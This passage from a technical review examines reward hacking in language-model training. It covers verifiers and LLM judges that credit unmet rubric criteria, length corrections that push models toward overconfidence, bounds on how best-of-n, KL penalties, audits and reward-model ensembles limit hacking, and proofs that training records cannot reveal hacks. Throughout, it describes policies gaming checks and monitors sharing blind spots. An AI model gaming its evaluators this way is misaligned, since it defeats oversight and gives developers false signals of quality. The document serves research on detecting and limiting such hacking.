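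A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same outputs against the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training. If the training verifier credited a criterion that the panel rejected, the researchers counted this as *verifier failure*. They tracked it with an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

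A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met now but did not 25 training steps earlier. The rate therefore covers what the policy has just learned to get credit for. The table also gives scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, on which the untrained model scored 0.214.

| Measure | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
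| Agreement with panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (medical run) | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 (medical run) | 0.277 | 0.316 |

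With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical task, and their exploitation rate rose by about 25 percentage points. The strong verifier kept the rate much lower and stopped it from growing, but didn't bring it to zero.

Some of the remaining exploitation may be ordinary disagreement between judges. On a separate set of responses labelled by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. But the exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it misses any error that even one panel member shares with the training verifier.

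The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36%, a verifier credited a requirement with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something the response did not say, and in 29% it accepted a related or vaguer claim in place of the right one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

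### The self-internalisation gap

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. At each checkpoint they put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sampled ten outputs for each of 300 questions. They then compared the probabilities that the same policy gave to these outputs with and without the rubric:

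gap = average of [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)], per token

This is the *self-internalisation gap*. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates a KL divergence between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric in the prompt.

The measure works only if the policy writes good answers throughout training when given the rubric. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, and never scored answers written without the rubric above 0.38.

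In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weak verifiers, the training reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when the panel's reward had peaked. The practical benefit of using the gap was modest. Across three policy sizes, the checkpoint where the gap peaked had a panel reward at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint, while the checkpoint chosen by training reward was 0.45% to 1.81% below. Each configuration ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

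### What the rubric leaves out

A verifier can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the same three panel models to compare responses from before and after training, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

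Training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63 on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics are a plausible explanation. About 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics. They also told the judges working without a rubric to pay special attention to false claims, which may have favoured the shorter answers.

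Replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But the self-internalisation gap does not detect this kind of failure, because it measures progress towards what the policy would write if it were following the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training.

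### Correcting one bias at a time

When developers find a flaw like excessive length, they can correct the reward for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can shift optimisation towards another flaw. They study corrections of the form

corrected reward = proxy reward − g × length

where g is the reward model's reliance on length, estimated from a fixed test set. They classify the result by comparing a policy optimised for the corrected reward with one optimised for the original:

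| Change in true reward | No other bias changes | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Another category covers corrections whose outcome depends on which test set the developers used to estimate g. The classification counts any change in another bias as "substitution", even a decrease.

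Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every output in the set.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the proxy reward is length + confidence + quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length completely. If the three features are normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference policy, then with a KL penalty of weight β,

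change in average confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β

With β = 1, the correction lowers quality by 0.5 if length and quality have a correlation of 0.5 among the reference policy's outputs, and raises it by 0.5 if the correlation is −0.5. The test set is identical in both cases, so every score computed on it is the same.

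The proof requires the test outputs to come from a different source than the reference policy, as they do in standard benchmarks for reward models. If they come from the reference policy, developers can estimate the result of optimisation by giving more weight to outputs with high rewards. This estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours outputs that the reference policy rarely produces.

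A second theorem shows that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and the other biases on outputs from the optimised policies. Developers still need a measure of the true reward and a list of biases to watch. A bias missing from the list can grow unnoticed.

The researchers showed substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an open reward model and subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens of response. They averaged four runs at each setting. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model must answer in its own words, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test.

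| Penalty per 100 tokens | Response length | Stated confidence | TriviaQA accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the heaviest penalty, the model wrote shorter answers, as intended, but became more confident and less often correct. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy close to the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which reward models tend to score lower. They didn't test directly whether training rewarded confidence, and accuracy fell far more than confidence rose, so the penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way.

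The researchers also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, using each model to pick the best of 64 responses. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But this selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With this correction, the selected responses got better for two reward models and worse for two others. The second correction, which removes a length signal from the reward model's internal activations, improved the selected responses for four of the five. Correcting a single bias can therefore work, but none of the 30 published studies the researchers surveyed reported enough to show that a bias was gone and no other had replaced it.

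### Do more checks just make a new proxy?

Developers might combine a verifier, a reward model and a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning. The objection is that training still turns their verdicts into one score, which is a new proxy with its own errors and under the same optimisation pressure as the old one. More capable policies explore more possible exploits, and longer tasks offer more of them, so developers who patch each hack as they find it may fall behind. The policy can also get unlimited feedback from the evaluator, but the evaluator has only a limited number of human judgements from which to learn what people want.

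The combined score is a proxy, but some proxies are much harder to exploit than others. An added check helps if its errors differ from those of the existing evaluator. Damani and colleagues' discriminator, for example, caught hacks that had passed the tests. Two checks that each miss 10% of hacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same hacks.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak and strong verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that a second LLM judge may add less. Ensembles of reward models have a similar weakness if all their members learn from the same flawed preferences.

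A check also doesn't have to catch every hack, as long as hacking earns less than honest work. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability p and earns 1 when it does. A hack earns 1 unless the check catches it, which happens with probability d, and then it earns 0. Honest work pays better on average when

p > 1 − d

If the check catches 90% of hacks, honest work has a higher expected reward than hacking on any task the model can solve more than 10% of the time. On a task it solves only 2% of the time, hacking has five times the expected reward of honest work. On an impossible task, only hacking can earn reward, so developers can also reduce hacking by removing such tasks or letting the model report them.

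However, the detection rate d differs between kinds of hack. If a check catches one kind 99% of the time and another only 40% of the time, the second kind earns an average reward of 0.6, and training will favour it over honest work on any task that the policy solves less than 60% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on the detection rate for the least detectable hack that training finds, which may be far below the average that developers measured beforehand.

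## Why might a limit and a check work better together?

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, points out that a verifier's published calibration stops holding once a policy trains against that verifier. A limit on optimisation keeps the policy's outputs closer to the ones on which developers tested the check. The check removes some of the bad outputs that the limit still allows. Whether this works depends on the kind of limit, what developers know about the check's errors, and how often the reference policy hacks.

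### How a limit preserves a check's accuracy

The n-fold cap that best-of-n puts on the probability of any single output also applies to any group of outputs, including the group that the check misjudges. If the check misjudges a share e of the reference policy's outputs, then

share misjudged after best-of-n ≤ n × e

In the earlier example of a hard coding problem, unlimited training cut a verifier's accuracy from 99% to 9%. With a 20-fold cap, its accuracy could not have fallen below 80%.

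The bound holds no matter which outputs the check misjudges or how strongly the proxy favours them. This matters because developers can't know in advance which hack training will find, or how well the check will detect it. With a cap, they only need to know the check's average error rate on the reference policy's outputs, which they can measure.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the reference policy hacks 1% of the time, and that a check catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs. Suppose also that every hack outscores every honest output on the proxy, which is the worst case. Best-of-n then returns a hack whenever any candidate is a hack.

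Without the check, best-of-20 returns a hack with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The general 20-fold cap gives 20%.

The check can filter the outputs before the proxy ranks them. Out of 100,000 outputs, 1,000 are hacks and 99,000 are honest. The check passes 100 of the hacks and 98,010 of the honest outputs, so 0.10% of what remains is hacks. Best-of-20 on the filtered outputs returns a hack about 2% of the time. Filtering requires little extra sampling here, because it takes 20.4 draws on average to collect 20 candidates that pass.

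| Candidates (n) | Returns a hack, no check | Returns a hack, with check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The check makes hacks about ten times rarer, so a search has to be about ten times longer to find one. But the check can't guarantee that an unlimited search won't find a hack.

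The check also lets developers who already use a limit optimise much more at the same risk. In the table, best-of-2 without the check is as risky as best-of-20 with it. If the proxy scores of honest outputs follow a normal distribution, the best of 2 averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 averages 1.87.

The danger comes from picking the highest score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed a system that instead submits a random candidate from those the verifier accepts. Its success rate is

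precision × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where s is the probability that the verifier accepts a single output, and precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. More candidates make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the precision. In the worked example, a random choice among the filtered outputs would be a hack 0.10% of the time for any n. When a system picks the top score, its success rate tends towards the precision among the highest-scoring outputs as n grows. In the example that precision is zero, because all of the highest-scoring outputs are hacks.

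### Why the kind of limit matters

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the distribution it samples. For best-of-20, the bound is 2.05. A KL divergence of 2.05 alone gives a much weaker safety guarantee than using best-of-20, so another policy with the same divergence may not be as safe.

The reason is the data-processing inequality, which *Optimal Best Markovian Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2019) gives in the form needed here. Sorting outputs into two groups, hacks and honest outputs, can't increase the KL divergence between two policies. If the reference policy hacks with probability r and the new policy with probability p, then

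p × ln(p / r) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r)) ≤ KL

With r = 1% and a KL divergence of 2.05, p can be as high as 59%. The check lowers r to 0.10%, but at the same KL divergence p can still reach 39%.

| Limit | Most hacks, no check | Most hacks, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| Any policy with a 20-fold cap | 20% | 2.0% |
| Any policy with a KL divergence of 2.05 | 59% | 39% |

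The check removes 90% of the hacks but lowers the KL bound by only a third. A KL limit restricts the average logarithm of the change in probability, so a policy can use its whole KL budget to make the hacks the check misses nearly 400 times more likely.

Training with a KL penalty can reach these bounds. If the proxy scores every hack 5β higher than every honest output, the optimal policy hacks about 59% of the time without the check. Adding the check while keeping β the same lowers this rate to about 13%. The rate rises to 39% only if the developers also lower β until the KL divergence is back at 2.05. A fixed penalty weight therefore preserves more of the check's benefit than a fixed KL budget.

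### When do accepted errors grow?

These calculations assume developers know that the check catches 90% of hacks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what developers can learn without knowing the catch rate. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a verifier gives each response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.

They define a hack as a wrong response that the verifier accepts. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so any fall in correctness must come from hacks. Over-generous verifiers are a real problem in training. Arunkumar and colleagues found that policies hacked a second over-generous verifier with a different design even more than the one that ignored irrelevant features.

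The average reward is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is the share of correct responses plus the share of hacks. Training raises this sum and has no preference between its two parts. Moya and colleagues modelled training as a smooth path that always follows the gradient of the reward. Let h be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let v_C, v_H and v_R be the directions of parameter change that most increase the log probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses. The hacked share grows exactly when

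(v_H − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + h × ‖v_H − v_C‖² > 0

The left term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, is positive when learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also makes hacks more likely relative to correct responses. For example, if both hacks and correct answers end in a neatly formatted result, learning the format might help hacks more than correct answers. The right term, *hack bias*, is never negative, and it grows with h because hacks that are already common contribute more to the gradient.

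A growing share of hacks doesn't always reduce correctness, because the policy may also be getting more responses accepted. Correctness falls only when the shift towards hacks lowers it by more than the higher acceptance raises it.

Moya and colleagues tested this in contextual bandits, simple tasks in which a policy makes one choice per prompt. They knew which responses were correct and could compute every gradient exactly. The runs below differed only in their starting mix of hacks and correct responses, and in each the verifier initially accepted two-thirds of responses.

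| Initial hacked share | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell |

In this set-up, the hacked share initially grows only if it starts above 25%. A reference policy that seldom hacks therefore gives training a better starting point and can also change its direction. The threshold depends on the task. With the initial hacked share held at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected responses determined whether correctness started falling early or did not fall at all.

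These results also qualify the earlier finding that the optimal policy under a KL penalty preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded outputs, because those odds may change during training. In the simplest case, a policy has one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Without a KL penalty, whichever accepted response is more common at the start, the correct one or the hack, gains on the other.

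### What verifier feedback can't reveal

Moya and colleagues proved three limits on how well developers can detect the growth of hacking from the training run itself. These limits hold even when developers have a record of every prompt, response, reward, probability and gradient.

The training record can't show whether hacks exist, because it would be the same whether every accepted response was correct or some were wrong. The verifier would give the same rewards in both cases, so training would make the same updates. Any alarm based on that record is equally likely to go off in either case, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

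Even if developers know that hacks exist, they can't tell from the record which accepted responses are hacks. Any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong fits the record just as well as the same labelling with every label reversed. So for any accepted response, a monitor must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two labellings.

Developers might settle for less, such as an update that makes hacks rarer without making correct responses rarer, which Moya and colleagues call *selective control*. This can't be guaranteed either, because if the labels are reversed, the same update that made hacks rarer makes correct responses rarer.

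These results rule out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling. A monitor can still work on a particular task if developers know something about what makes a response correct. For example, they may know that legitimate solutions never edit the test file.

Adding a second check doesn't settle which labelling is true if nobody has measured that check's accuracy, because its verdicts also stay the same when the labels are reversed. Developers have to compare the check's verdicts with answers they know to be right or wrong, as they would to obtain the 90% in the worked example.

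### Why regularisation doesn't escape these limits

A KL penalty depends on the policy and the reference policy, neither of which contains information about which accepted responses are correct. It therefore can't guarantee selective control. It does limit how much the probability of hacking can change:

change in hack probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

Moya and colleagues also proved that when training starts from the reference policy, the KL divergence stays below (1 − initial acceptance rate) / β. If the verifier accepts 80% of responses at the start and β is 10, the KL divergence is at most 0.02, and the hack probability can rise by at most 10 percentage points. This limit is useful if the reference policy rarely hacks. At a KL divergence of 2.05, however, the limit on the rise exceeds 100 percentage points, so it gives no information.

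Gradient regularisation has the same limitation, because it uses only the verifier's reward. If a verifier accepts everything, the gradient is zero and the method does nothing, however many responses are wrong. Ackermann and colleagues could link flat peaks to accurate rewards because they assumed that similar responses deserve similar rewards, which is an assumption about correctness.

Moya and colleagues illustrated this by judging the same bandit runs under two opposite labellings. Without regularisation, every recorded update was selective under the first labelling and none was under the second. With the strongest regularisation, none was selective under the first and fewer than a quarter were under the second. Which labelling had more selective updates therefore depended on the regularisation strength, and the training record could not show which labelling was true.

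A penalty that pulls the policy towards the reference policy can even do harm. Moya and colleagues analysed one that restores the reference policy's relative odds between two accepted responses, one correct and one a hack. If the policy has already learned to favour the correct response more than the reference policy does, the penalty makes the hack more common again.

### Adding audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted response is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits in a method called *projected audit correction*. Each training step combines the usual update, which raises acceptance, with a correction that makes the audited hacks less likely.

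Suppressing hacks can also suppress correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters. The method therefore removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. Accepted responses are either correct or hacks, so if the correction then reduces hacks, it increases correct responses by the same amount.

They proved that this achieves selective control if the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards hacks. They also derived a bound on the hacked share h at time t:

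h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × h(0) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the weight on the correction, κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is, and D is an upper limit on the push towards hacks. The initial hacked share matters less over time, leaving a ceiling of D / (4λκ). For example, if D is 0.4 and λκ is 2, the ceiling is 5%.

The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and audits without mistakes. It also requires κ to hold throughout training, but a correction that works well for one policy may weaken as the policy changes.

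In the bandit experiments with a small neural network as the policy, projected audit correction reduced hacks and increased correct responses. Without the projection, audit correction initially reduced both. Under gradient regularisation, hacks increased.

The researchers then tried the method on a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The table shows results on new prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

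| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Audit correction, no projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected audit correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Audit correction, no projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected audit correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

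Auditing a random quarter of the accepted responses cut the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72, with little loss of accuracy. Because the selection was random, no type of hack was permanently exempt. Each audited hack counted four times to make up for the unaudited ones. Very sparse audits would make this weighted estimate noisy.

The projection sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. With full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

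None of the language-model runs used a KL penalty, so the experiment shows that correctness labels help but doesn't test combining them with a limit. It does show that audits can help when a limit would not. The starting policy hacked more often than it answered correctly, so staying close to it would have preserved the hacking. The task was also unusually easy to audit, since a program could mark every answer exactly.

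### Corrupted rewards and the open question

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studied both limits on optimisation and richer feedback. In its model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward in each one. In some states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning it differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum observed reward.

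They used a similar reversal argument to prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about the corruption. For any true reward function, there is an opposite one that could have produced the same observations. The reward for showering could be genuine and the reward for baking a cake corrupt, as far as the robot can tell from its observations.

Everitt and colleagues then assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt. Even so, in the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward still lost nearly all the reward it could have earned, and so did one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward.

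One of their solutions is richer feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most k states give corrupt information, the agent can learn the true reward from a majority vote among more than 2k states, or from a single state known to be safe. Like an evaluator check, this adds information that the original reward lacks.

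Their other solution is quantilisation. The agent picks at random from all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a share f of states is corrupt, and that high rewards are common enough for at least a share √f of states to reach a threshold of 1 − √f. At most √f of the states above the threshold can then be corrupt, and the others have a true reward of at least 1 − √f. Compared with the highest possible reward of 1,

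average loss of true reward ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 6%.

They tested this in a small grid world. One corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, goal tiles gave a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs.

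| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Quantiliser, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The quantiliser did best when good tiles clearly outnumbered the corrupt one. Its results varied widely between runs because it earned almost nothing when it happened to settle on the corrupt tile.

Everitt and colleagues left open whether quantilisation could give a stronger bound when richer feedback is good but not quite good enough to reveal the true reward. Their formula suggests the possible gain in a simple case. If feedback identified nine-tenths of the corrupt states and the agent avoided them, f would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the maximum loss from about 6% to 2%. This assumes that the feedback is right about the states it rules out and that enough good states remain.

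### When the reference policy already hacks

The worked example starts with a policy that hacks 1% of the time. If the policy hacked 30% of the time, 4.1% of the outputs that passed the same check would be hacks, and best-of-20 could return a hack 57% of the time.

A low hack rate can also be misleading on hard tasks. Suppose the reference policy hacks 1% of the time and solves the problem honestly only 0.5% of the time. After the same check, 17% of the apparent successes are hacks, and developers who keep sampling until they get an apparent success will end up with a hack that often.

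*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

share wrong = (1 − α) × ε / ρ

Here α is the probability that an answer is correct, ε is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ is the probability that it accepts an answer, right or wrong. If ε is 1% and ρ is 2%, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. When human experts rechecked accepted maths solutions, they found more errors on problems where the model had needed more attempts. LLM judges underestimated this error rate.

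Further search can do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models repeated attempts at coding problems, with a penalty for false positives, meaning code that passes the tests but contains subtle bugs. A few attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where false positives are more likely. Returns soon diminish and then become negative. If the penalty for a false positive is large enough relative to the benefit of a correct solution, the best number of attempts is zero. A sensible limit therefore depends on task difficulty as well as the average hack rate.

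### When the proxy and the check share errors

In the worked example, the check catches 90% of hacks. If it shared most of the proxy's errors and caught only 10%, best-of-20 would return a hack 17% of the time, compared with 18% without a check.

LLM judges often share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference comparisons. The correlation between different Gemini judges was about the same, at 0.40, so choosing a judge from another provider may not reduce shared errors much. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine frontier judges is worth only about two independent votes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a panel can't by itself identify an error that all its members endorse.

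Mixing stronger and weaker judges can give more independent evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six frontier judges were worth 1.88 independent votes on RewardBench, and adding five open-weight judges raised this to 3.83. But the panel with the most independent evidence didn't always have the most accurate majority vote, because independent judges can still be inaccurate.

Adding judges can even make the combined check worse. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on a maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote lowers precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. For example, if voting raises the acceptance of correct answers from 80% to 88% but that of wrong answers from 20% to 26%, a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Iyengar found that voting by LLM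 judges increased false acceptances by the larger factor on the maths benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

Agreement between judges is therefore a poor measure of how well a check will work alongside a limit. Developers need to know how often the check catches outputs that score highly on the proxy but are known to be wrong.

### When the reference policy changes between rounds

The bounds so far cover one round of optimisation. Developers often run several, and may use the policy from one round as the reference policy for the next. The limit then applies to each round separately, while the total drift keeps growing.

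The table extends the worked example by assuming that each new policy exactly reproduces the results of best-of-20 in the previous round. In the middle column, the check misses the same kinds of hack in every round. In the last column, its errors are independent from round to round.

| Round | Hacks, no check | Hacks, same errors each round | Hacks, fresh errors each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
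| 2 | 98% | 34% | 4.1% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 8.2% |

If the check always makes the same errors, it removes hacks only in the first round. It can't detect the hacks that survive, so it delays their takeover by about one round. If it makes new errors each round, hacks spread much more slowly, but their share still roughly doubles each round, because best-of-20 multiplies rare hacks by about 20 and the check removes only nine-tenths of them.

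A KL penalty has the same problem when developers reset the reference policy between rounds. Resetting can improve results, as the earlier comparison of methods showed, but the guarantee from any single round no longer applies to the final policy.

Developers can respond by updating the check, the starting policy or both. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of training in which the reward model also improves, and measures the results with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the reward models became more accurate, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original base policy was most robust, but left less freedom to optimise. Restarting also prevents hacks from building up in the starting policy, so a bound like the one in the worked example applies afresh to each round.

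## What happens when better reward models are combined with a KL penalty?

A better reward model leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, and a KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift to exploit those that remain. In most experiments that use both, a better reward model lets developers lighten the penalty and keep more of the gains from training. The main danger is an error that the improved reward model still makes with confidence, because a lighter penalty gives the policy more room to exploit it.

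### Scoring with several reward models

A *reward model ensemble* scores each output with several reward models and combines the results, in the hope that an output that fools one of them won't fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to R_k:

mean score = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst-case score = min(R₁, …, R_k)

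uncertainty-weighted score = mean score − λ × variance of the scores

The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules are conservative because disagreement between the models lowers the reward. In the uncertainty-weighted rule, the weight λ sets the size of this reduction. The table applies the three rules to invented scores from five reward models, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
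|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hack that fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |
| Hack that fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the models' scores still lets the hack that fools one model beat the good answer, while both conservative rules reject that hack. None of the rules helps against the hack that fools all five models.

The scores also need a common zero point. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so one model might score every answer to a prompt three points lower than the others do. The minimum across the models would then nearly always be that model's score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a small term to each reward model's training objective, which pulls the two scores in a pair towards a sum of zero.

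### An early test of the combination

Coste and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' gold-model method to open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the main proxy reward models had 44 million and the gold model had 7 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of outputs for 46,000 prompts. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

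They then trained policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models.

| Scoring | KL weight | Result under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | Below 0.2 | Overoptimisation |
| One reward model | 0.2 | No overoptimisation, but a much lower gold score |
| Conservative ensemble | 0 | Less overoptimisation and a higher gold score than one model |
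| Conservative ensemble | 0.01 | No overoptimisation and no notable loss of gold score |

With one reward model, the KL penalty had to be large enough to stop the policy from exploiting that model's worst errors, and it penalised good changes at the same rate. A conservative ensemble gives little reward for errors on which its members disagree, so the penalty could be 20 times smaller.

The disagreement between reward models during training fits this explanation. With noisy labels and mean scoring, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold, which suggests the policy was moving towards outputs that only some of the models overrated. With uncertainty-weighted scoring, the variance grew by only about 20%, and slightly less with a KL penalty of 0.01. Mean scoring also needed a KL weight of 0.1 to reach its best final result on noisy labels, ten times the weight that suited the conservative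 rules.

The combination still worked when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. The conservative ensembles also beat single reward models when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Ensembles of four and five performed about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

Choosing the single most accurate reward model would not have prevented overoptimisation in the same way. Under best-of-n, the reward model with the highest validation loss (the worst fit to held-out preferences) was not overoptimised, while others with lower losses were.

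### Why best-of-n needed no penalty

In the best-of-n experiments, conservative ensembles showed no overoptimisation at any n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With clean labels, their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to about 75% higher. Mean scoring still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels.

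These ensembles had no KL penalty, but best-of-12,500 sampling still limited optimisation because it can't make any output more than 12,500 times as likely. PPO has no such cap. The test was also fairly gentle, because Coste and colleagues found that with clean labels, overoptimisation was hard to observe in this range even with a single reward model. The result therefore doesn't show that an ensemble would be safe however large n is.

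*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a bound that shows how an ensemble and a limit on n work together. Suppose J reward models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their mean score is

v = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with this variance, and errors that are constant across a prompt are set aside, then

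expected overstatement of the selected output's quality ≤ √(2 × v × log n)

The bound depends only on the product of v and log n, so developers can lower it by reducing either one. When five reward models with independent errors are used to choose the best of 12,500 outputs, the bound is the same as for one reward model choosing among about 7. The equivalent number rises to about 290 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to the full 12,500 if they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of reward models would only lower the equivalent to about 110. The bound applies to mean scoring but not to the worst-case rule.

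### Do ensemble members make the same mistakes?

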